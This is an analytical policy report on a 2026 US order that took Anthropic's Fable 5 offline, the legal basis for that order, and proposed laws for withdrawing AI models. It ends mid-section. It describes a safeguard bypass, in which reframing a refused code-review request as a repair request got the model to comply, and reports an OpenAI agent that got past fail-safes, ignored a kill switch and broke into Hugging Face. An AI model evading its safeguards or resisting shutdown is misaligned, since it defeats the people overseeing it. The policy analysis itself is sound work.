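The two sides describe Amazon's discovery differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the demonstration the company reviewed revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known.

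Anthropic showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She believes she is the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. Moussouris says that defenders do this every day and that it doesn't count as a bypass.

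Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. Of these models, Kimi K2.7 matters most because its weights are public.

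If these tests are right, Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new. Those results don't show what more the technique could have achieved. Known and planted flaws let researchers check a model's answers, but finding them doesn't require the abilities that make Mythos unusual. A better test would be whether the technique could get Fable 5 to find a difficult flaw that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the company is judging its own product.

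| Claim | Who makes it | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| The technique got Fable 5 to find software flaws | Amazon; Anthropic agrees | Moussouris read the paper |
| It opened Mythos's full cyber abilities | The administration's side | No public evidence; Moussouris disagrees after reading the paper |
| Weaker models can do the same | Anthropic | Moussouris thinks other capable models can, but doesn't report testing them |
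| Anthropic refused to fix or pull the model | Sacks | None, because the calls were private |
| Fable 5's safeguards are very strong | Anthropic | Government testers agreed, by Anthropic's account |

Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to rescind the order. They are well placed to judge what defenders need, but Moussouris says those who had signed hadn't read the paper, so their letter is not independent evidence about the bypass.

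A more worrying claim concerns a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) repeats a report that the head of adversarial testing at the UK's AI institute spoke of "substantial progress" towards one shortly before the order. If officials knew this, they had a better reason to act than Amazon's paper gave them. But the report is second-hand, and at the end of June Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal bypass for Fable 5.

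### Whether the bypass was the real reason

Some people suspected the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models unless autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance were excluded. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which kept its models out of military work. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the labelling was unlawful retaliation, according to *Tribunale Usa*, a report by the Italian news outlet TGCOM24.

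The ruling makes the suspicion about the June order more reasonable but doesn't prove it. A different department issued the order, and Amazon's warning is enough to explain the timing. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes.

The news site Semafor reported another possible motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this when the two discussed the bypass. If this was an important reason for the order, the government asked for the wrong remedy, because repairing Fable 5's filters would not affect someone who already had access to Mythos.

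### What the new filter achieved

Anthropic says the new filter works more than 99% of the time against the technique in Amazon's report. That figure doesn't cover other techniques, including any that nobody has reported. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Even against that technique, the filter probably does little good. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so a user may get much the same help. The filter prevents very little harm if Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor, but it would matter more if the technique could have drawn something more dangerous out of Fable 5.

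Blocking more harmless requests hinders defenders, among others. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the safeguards interrupt defensive work and pass it to weaker models.

### How an "is informed" letter works

Commerce used a procedure from the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on what companies may send abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, and the government doesn't have to publish a draft rule for comment first, as it usually would. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

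A letter like this suits a chip sale, where the manufacturer knows who ordered the chips and can hold the shipment while it applies for a licence. Anthropic had users all over the world, and Steptoe points out that keeping the models available would have required licences covering all the foreign nationals among them.

Lutnick's choice of legal provisions was also odd. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that one of them concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a few countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from every country, including allies, without explaining which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. He also relied on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law fits an AI model better, but it still requires the government to show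 that something is being exported.

### Whether using a model is an export

Suppose Fable 5 is running on a server in Virginia and a Canadian asks it to check some code. Commerce's order treats the Canadian as receiving an export, whether they are at home in Canada or in Ohio on a temporary visa.

For the Canadian at home, an export means sending or taking the controlled item out of the United States. The model's weights are the obvious item to control, but they stay in Virginia, and only an answer crosses the border. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. He sees a sign of this in a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January. The bill would extend the controls to remote access, which would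 hardly be necessary if the law already covered it.

Nothing crosses a border when the Canadian in Ohio uses the model, so Commerce has to rely on a rule about "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign. An engineer in Ohio may therefore need a licence to show secret chip designs to a Canadian colleague.

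The main difficulty is whether using Fable 5 counts as a "release" of technology. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Users of Fable 5 send questions and receive answers, but never see its weights, code or design. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. If it isn't one, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign nationals inside the United States.

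According to both the essay and Rozenshtein, the rules probably do cover access to the weights themselves. On that reading, Commerce could have restricted foreign engineers at Anthropic who work directly with the weights, but not the company's ordinary users.

Commerce could reply that users can extract the technology without seeing it, through distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software, which companies often supply as object code, the version that a computer runs. Skilled people can sometimes use object code to reconstruct the source code that programmers wrote, but the regulations still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make giving a foreigner access to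 a model a deemed export. This is a good argument, though the two cases aren't identical. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers copy its models by distillation, so the danger is more than theoretical.

Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user that kind of information, the answer might be an export even though the model wasn't. But this would cover only dangerous answers, and most questions people ask a model are harmless. To justify a complete ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends partly on the disputed facts about the bypass.

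Rozenshtein therefore considered the government's authority plausible but doubted that it reached all remote use. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer its legal basis. The Harvard Law Review essay, which draws on the published text, raises stronger doubts. It notes that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers, so the theory about answers doesn't fit his order. It also argues that Anthropic could plausibly rely on an exception for software that is already widely available.

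The essay finds other powers no better. Sanctions law, for example, can cover some cloud services, but it bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The sceptics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users, at least under existing rules, though no court has tested it.

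### The lawsuit

A court nearly had to rule on the order. Legion LegalTech, a small San Jose company whose software helps lawyers draft court documents, had built its product partly on Fable 5 and employed Canadians who worked from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC, asking the judge to cancel the order, and it planned to seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic wasn't a party to the suit.

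Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under export control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable 5 was protected informational material. It called the harm to its business "existential" because it couldn't recover lost time in a fast-moving industry.

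Commerce lifted the order a week later, and Legion voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). One of Legion's lawyers warns in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI faces the same threat until there are clear rules. The case ended without a ruling on whether access is an export, so the government could send another such letter and make the same argument.

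### Fast to impose, slower to undo

Anthropic took both models offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. A government can therefore withdraw a closed model about as quickly as the developer can, if the developer obeys.

Restoring Fable 5 took more than 18 days. Some delay was reasonable, since the government couldn't just take Anthropic's word that the bypass was harmless. But the main disagreement was whether weaker models could do the same things, and government testers could have started checking that on the first day by repeating Amazon's tasks on other models. A short suspension during those tests would have been easier to defend than an order with no end date.

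Nobody outside the government knew what Anthropic had to achieve, and the letter gave no details of the danger. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. They eventually accepted safeguards that Anthropic still admits people can bypass, with a new filter aimed mainly at one technique. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick as writing on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Another developer couldn't learn from that statement which safeguards would be appropriate.

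After lifting the order, Lutnick said Commerce and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", Paubox reports. But Anthropic hadn't needed approval to release the model. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review before release (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*). Ten days later, Commerce was in effect requiring a licence. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, but there was no published test for that level. Anthropic's proposal for grading bypasses would help with part of this. Members of Congress have since introduced bills on testing before release.

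### Too broad and too narrow

The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but it also cut Americans off completely. Security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access to it, and businesses that depended on Fable 5 lost it without notice. Because the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff, Rozenshtein worried that it might exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

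Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of their engineers. This probably overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover. But losing even a much smaller share of staff could slow an urgent repair.

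While the order kept Fable 5 offline, anyone could still download Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have used it for everything described in Amazon's report, with no company watching. A letter to Moonshot, its Chinese developer, couldn't have removed the copies people had already downloaded. The day after the shutdown, Z.AI published GLM-5.2 and advertised that no border would restrict access.

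Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report, but not in general. If someone had unlocked everything Mythos can do, no published model would have been a full substitute, and taking Fable 5 offline could have prevented serious harm until one was published. The order made much less sense as a response to abilities already available in a downloadable model.

The order worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights private. If the company had published them on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before Lutnick's letter arrived.

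## Who should have the legal power to withdraw a model

The Commerce Department used export rules to take Fable 5 offline because no US law defines when the government may withdraw an AI model. Members of Congress have since drafted such laws, and so has Anthropic. The European Union already has one, and China can suspend AI services under rules from 2023.

### The argument for a state power

1. When a released model is dangerous, much of the harm falls on people who neither built it nor chose to use it.
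2. The company running the model loses money by withdrawing it, so companies will sometimes keep a model running when they shouldn't.
3. Only the state can force a company to stop.
4. So the state should have the power to order a withdrawal.

If someone uses a model to help attack a town's water plant, the people who drink the water have no contract with the model's developer, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

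The second premise doesn't require companies to be reckless, only that some of them sometimes make the wrong decision. Anthropic paused its new releases in November without being ordered to, but in June it wouldn't pull Fable 5 when officials asked. Liability reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The third is true almost by definition. A cloud company can end a developer's contract, but the developer can find another. A court can order a company to stop, but courts are part of the state. The state can also bind every competitor in its territory at once. That partly answers Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause, that a company stopping alone would fall behind.

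The conclusion also assumes that officials would do more good than harm with the power, and most objections dispute this. But the Fable 5 order showed that a government can withdraw a model without a law written for that purpose, so refusing to pass one doesn't prevent bad orders. The Institute for Law & AI, where Charlie Bullock works, calls that order "a de facto licensing regime" and concludes that Congress urgently needs to legislate, whether or not the order was wise. Probably the best argument for a statute is that the US government has already withdrawn a model, and a statute could at least set conditions for doing it again.

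### What governments can do now

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can test the model before making a request, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger. It can also negotiate with the provider and make the provider's promises binding.

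Article 93 lets the Commission demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It doesn't repeat that test for withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". It would be odd if the Commission needed less evidence to have a model withdrawn than to have it repaired, and a court would probably ask why a milder measure wouldn't be enough. The withdrawal power covers only the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking users there.

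China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* let regulators suspend a service offered to the public in China if its provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a lesser one. The same rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so a regulator could suspend a chatbot for criticising the Communist Party as well as for helping with weapons. Opponents of a withdrawal power in other countries fear similar political use.

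The United States has mostly relied on cooperation. The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review before release. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that week that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The White House reportedly plans to extend its framework to frontier open-weight models, which would be an improvement, but as long as the review is voluntary, a developer can skip it, or fail it and release the model anyway.

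California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the signs of an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. These laws make it easier for outsiders to learn about a danger, but none of them lets a state official withdraw a model. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

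### The AI Kill Switch Act

The first big House proposal of the summer, the Great American AI Act, appeared on 4 June. It relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Over the next seven weeks, Commerce shut down Fable 5, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 23 July, members introduced two bills that would let the government stop a model.

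The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is a U.S. House bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require companies to keep the ability to limit, suspend and shut down their largest systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents.

The first of these duties is easier to defend, because an order is useless if the company can't carry it out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent got past several fail-safes and didn't respond to a kill switch, so people had to stop it manually.

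The bill has two size thresholds. Training the system must have used more than $100 million worth of computing power at current US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for instance through an API, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill requires Homeland Security to review each year who is covered, weighing the burden on small businesses against the need to include companies whose work could affect national security.

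The number of operations needed to reach the training threshold depends on the price of computing. At the rental price used earlier for the EU's one-third rule, $100 million buys about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations. If rental prices halved, a model would need twice as many operations to be covered. Unless the department kept adjusting for falling prices, the law would gradually stop covering models as powerful as those it covers now.

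The revenue threshold could exclude the newest models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The bill is unclear about whether the $500 million must come from a single model or can come from all of a company's large models. Under the first reading, the bill wouldn't have covered Fable 5 in 2026. Under the second, Anthropic would probably have qualified.

A bigger problem is that Homeland Security could act only after a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. In a covered incident, a model interferes with its own shutdown, hides from monitoring, escapes control, or acts in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage.

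Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable 5 shutdown and the Hugging Face break-in, but this is doubtful in both cases. Amazon's researchers had found a way to misuse Fable 5, but the model hadn't escaped anyone's control. The bill's definition of loss of control includes a model pursuing a goal its developer never intended, and an official could argue that this covers a model helping an attacker, though that reading seems strained. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Homeland Security might reply that the test was no longer "in a controlled environment", as the bill requires, once the agents had got out.

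### The FRONTIER Act

The other bill of 23 July was the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $350 million at the same rental price.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even before anyone is hurt. The model must threaten to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The danger must also come from one of a few causes, including help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control.

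If the Secretary used the power on 1 May, the steps would run roughly as follows:

- **1 May:** The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
- **By 11 May:** The developer can ask for a hearing, at which Commerce must justify the order.
- **Within 30 days of that request:** Commerce must decide.
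- **15 June at the latest:** The provisional order expires, unless Commerce has replaced it with a final order based on written findings.
- **90 days after any final order:** That order expires too, though Commerce can renew it repeatedly if it makes a new finding each time.

Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. Anthropic never received such conditions in June.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent much of the improvisation seen in June, but perhaps not all of it. Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied partly on a rule about military intelligence, and a future secretary could send a similar letter citing spying rather than catastrophic risk.

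### Anthropic's draft and the Senate's

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own bill, the AEGIS Act. The bill uses the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act, but Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to stop a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, and no other agency could act.

Tom's Hardware reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico these were "sensible policies", and Business Today notes that the draft borrows language from California law. The high threshold leaves the government out of disputes over less serious harm. If a bypass helped criminals steal $2,000 from each of 100,000 people, the $200 million loss would be very serious but only a fifth of the threshold. Police, consumer law and the courts would have to deal with it.

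Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts observes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power might still have applied, because the threshold concerns what could happen, but Commerce would have to convince a judge that something unprecedented was about to happen.

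Anthropic also has an interest here, since it is the only developer that Washington has shut down. It objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to halt models, and its disagreements with senators held up a deal, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Still, its plan gives the government more power than OpenAI's. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator can't block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

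By September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill's text was not public when Stan (2026) described these terms in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. A power to block a release may not include a power to withdraw a model later.

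| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Role of courts | Penalties | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 (in force) | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Review afterwards | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Covered if supplied in the EU, but copies remain |
| China's 2023 rules (in force) | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Regulators | Review afterwards | Suspension, and penalties under other laws | Only public services in China |
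| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland Security | Federal appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Only large hosted services |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Review of final orders; very little review of provisional ones | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Covers altered versions, but binds only the developer and those working with it |
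| AEGIS Act (private draft) | Same numbers, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Approval before any suspension | Not public | Not public |
| Senate draft | Model judged unsafe | Government body not settled | Company can challenge the decision | Not public | Might stop publication; later powers unclear |

A model that earned $20 billion a year would bring in about $55 million a day, so its developer could pay the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum daily fine and still make money. The FRONTIER Act's threat of prison would probably worry executives more. Both bills also let the government go to court to enforce an order.

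### Officials who favour or punish a company

A president who can withdraw a company's main product could use that power to punish the company. A federal judge has already found that the Pentagon unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in another matter. Officials could also favor a company by overlooking a danger in its model while withdrawing another company's model for a similar danger.

The FRONTIER Act gives this power to the Secretary of Commerce alone. The Secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security, whom the Secretary appoints, but can ignore the advice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. Whatever the investigation finds, a law shouldn't depend on public trust in one official's motives.

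The bill's safeguards have two gaps that Congress could easily fix. Congress must receive every order within three days, and Commerce must publish final orders, though it can redact them. But Commerce doesn't have to publish provisional orders, so the public might know little about a shutdown that lasted up to 45 days. Commerce must also prepare a technical assessment before making its finding, but only if it has already published relevant methods, so a secretary who published none would avoid the requirement.

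Anthropic's safeguard is stronger because a judge with a lifetime appointment would have to agree before a model was withdrawn. It is also slower, and if someone was already using a bypass to attack a power grid, even a day spent preparing evidence could allow serious damage.

The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, because courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until Commerce replaced it with a final one. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, so the dispute could have ended before a judge was allowed to consider whether the danger was real.

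Sharing the power between the Commerce Department and the courts would work better than giving it to either alone. Commerce could suspend a model immediately, but the order would expire after about a week unless a judge extended it. The exact length is arbitrary, but a week would leave time to repeat a disputed test on other models and would limit the damage from a mistaken order.

Judges can't easily correct a government department that favours a company by doing nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but the department only has to consider acting. Requiring it to answer the evaluator in writing, with a copy to Congress, would make it harder for the department to quietly protect a favoured company.

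### Officials who don't know enough

The developer usually knows the most about its model, while officials may hear about a danger from a competitor or a brief demonstration. In June, the government and Anthropic disagreed about what a single research paper showed.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft rely on outside evaluators to reduce this problem. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but a developer that chooses its own evaluator can still choose a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department license evaluators and withdraw an evaluator's licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem, which gives evaluators a good reason to be strict. However, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion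 in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator, so a smaller company with a dangerous model could go without one.

The EU instead lets the Commission test models itself. This means companies don't pay the people who evaluate them, but the Commission has to recruit staff who could earn far more working for those companies.

Even well-informed officials face a difficult choice, because shutdowns are expensive. Suppose a model earns $20 billion a year. Suspending it for 45 days would cost its developer about $2.5 billion in revenue. If the danger was a 3% chance of $1 billion in damage, with no threat to life, the expected harm would be $30 million, far too little to justify a full suspension. But if the developer could remove the danger by blocking requests about industrial control software, which bring in 1% of the model's revenue, the block would cost about $25 million over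 the same period and would be worth doing.

These figures are invented, and revenue only roughly measures what people lose, but they show why a law should allow narrow orders. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce restrict particular users, purposes or means of access. The AI Kill Switch Act calls for a "proportionate" response and directs Homeland Security to consider backup systems and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concern about businesses that depend on a suspended model, and the hospital with its dosing assistant would be one of them.

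### Free speech

An order to withdraw a chatbot stops its users from receiving answers, and American courts haven't settled whether those answers are protected speech. A federal appeals court did rule on published software in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court might treat a model's weights differently because nobody can read them the way programmers read source code.

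Even if the First Amendment applies, it wouldn't prevent every order to withdraw a model. The government has a much better case for stopping a model that helps people make weapons than for stopping one with unwelcome political opinions. Unlike China's rules, the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is limited to the first kind of model, and it excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere.

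Procedure matters too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. If judges applied similar rules to AI models, Anthropic's draft would fit them well, but the FRONTIER Act might not, because a company could wait a long time to get to court. The Act allows constitutional challenges during that time, but only to the law itself or to the Secretary's authority, so a company that accepted the law but claimed that one order punished its opinions might still have to wait. Making orders lapse after a week unless a judge approved them would largely solve this problem as well.

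Officials can also pressure a company without issuing an order. The Great American AI Act would have required a study of this, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). A private call suggesting that a developer withdraw a model would be hard to control by statute, because the company might comply without telling anyone.

### Foreign competitors

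If the US government suspends an American model, the model's customers may move to a Chinese one. The United States would lose business, and the danger might remain. In The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte says that regulation has to keep up "without undermining American innovation", so his bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models.

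Supporters of a shutdown power reply that customers will trust AI more if someone can stop it. In Lieu's announcement, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." A hospital choosing an assistant may well trust AI more for this reason, but that doesn't help a company whose product is offline while a competitor's is still running.

A better safeguard is to apply the same rule to every model sold in the country, wherever its developer is based, as the EU does. The government should also have to check whether a foreign model already offers the same dangerous help. Anthropic's main defence in June was that the downloadable Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

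The FRONTIER Act is unclear about that defence. In one place it covers only weapons assistance that "is not publicly available", which suggests that Kimi K2.7 would count in Anthropic's favour. In another it excludes information only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", so Kimi K2.7, a foundation model, would not count. The second approach stops developers from using one dangerous model to excuse the next. But the first seems right for an emergency order, because shutting down one model achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable one the same day.

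### What the new Congress might do

None of the American proposals is law. A bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to be reintroduced in the next one. On 26 November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants it passed before January, when he joins the Democratic leadership.

Rep. Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November. The changes would mainly affect the states. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The revised bill would let states keep stricter laws, according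 to a new summary from Trahan reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full text wasn't available at the end of November.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, which makes a law more likely. But most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. President Trump could also veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. He has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". A narrow emergency power has a better chance than a full licensing system, partly because it would also limit what the next administration could do to a company.

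### A dangerous bypass of a closed model

Suppose the water-plant researcher reports the sequence of prompts on 1 May. The developer of the closed model starts work on a filter but refuses to suspend the model in the meantime, and attackers are beginning to discuss the sequence online.

The FRONTIER Act would handle this well if the model was large enough. The sequence produces attacks that no other available tool can write, and poisoned water could injure more than 50 people. Commerce could restrict the model that day, perhaps by ordering the developer to block all requests about industrial control systems until the filter was ready. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could ask a judge for the same restriction, and the outcome would depend on how quickly the judge could hear the case.

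The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not apply, because no covered incident has occurred. Homeland Security might have to wait until someone used the sequence to cause serious harm, and even then the company could say the model had done what its user asked. Lieu could fix this by letting the department act on a credible risk, the standard his bill already uses for the shutdown plans companies might have to keep ready.

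The European Commission could ask the developer to restrict the model and fine the developer for refusing, but the model might continue to operate outside the EU, where an attacker could still use it against a European water plant. China could suspend the service within its borders if the developer had broken Chinese rules. The power that Senate negotiators are reportedly considering would help here only if they extended it to cover models after release.

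Under current US law, the Commerce Department might send another export letter and hope that nobody challenged it. California could require the developer to report certain serious incidents, but couldn't order the developer to turn the model off.

### A dangerous capability in weights published abroad

In the second case, a developer in China publishes the weights in March. In May, testers find that an altered version can write the same attacks. Thousands of people have copies, and several American companies sell access to the model.

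Orders under the FRONTIER Act cover altered versions of a model, including fine-tuned and merged ones, but they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. An American hosting company that downloaded a Chinese developer's weights without any agreement probably isn't acting together with that developer, so the order probably wouldn't bind it. The developer could ignore the order if it had no staff or assets in the United States.

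The AI Kill Switch Act might work slightly better against hosts, because it covers companies that operate a system even if they didn't train it. If an American cloud company had earned $500 million from the model, Homeland Security could order the company to stop running it after a covered incident. Smaller hosts would be exempt, and so would anyone running a private copy. The model might also have cost less than $100 million to train, in which case the bill wouldn't apply at all.

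The European Commission could ask the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market, but the fine would matter much less to a company that had only put files online than to one that wanted to keep selling there. The Senate's reported power to block a release would not help, because the model would already have been out for two months.

The Chinese government has the most power over this developer. It could order the company to take down its own files and stop its service in China, but it couldn't order an American host to delete a copy. China's proposed export controls might also prevent the company from publishing a successor.

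The US government could do more if the developer were American and hadn't yet released the model's weights. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing weights as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new risk assessment by the time it released them. If the Commerce Department found an imminent catastrophic risk, it could stop the release while the developer still had the only copy. For a Chinese model, the US government would have to persuade the Chinese government to stop the release.

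## Why AI has no working system of recall, and what can stand in for one

None of the laws and bills on withdrawing models could get back the copies that people had already downloaded from the Chinese developer. Product safety regulators have organised recalls of cars, toys and medicines for decades. Closed AI models have parts of a recall system, but some of the essential parts can't exist for models with published weights, whatever laws governments pass.

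### What counts as a recall

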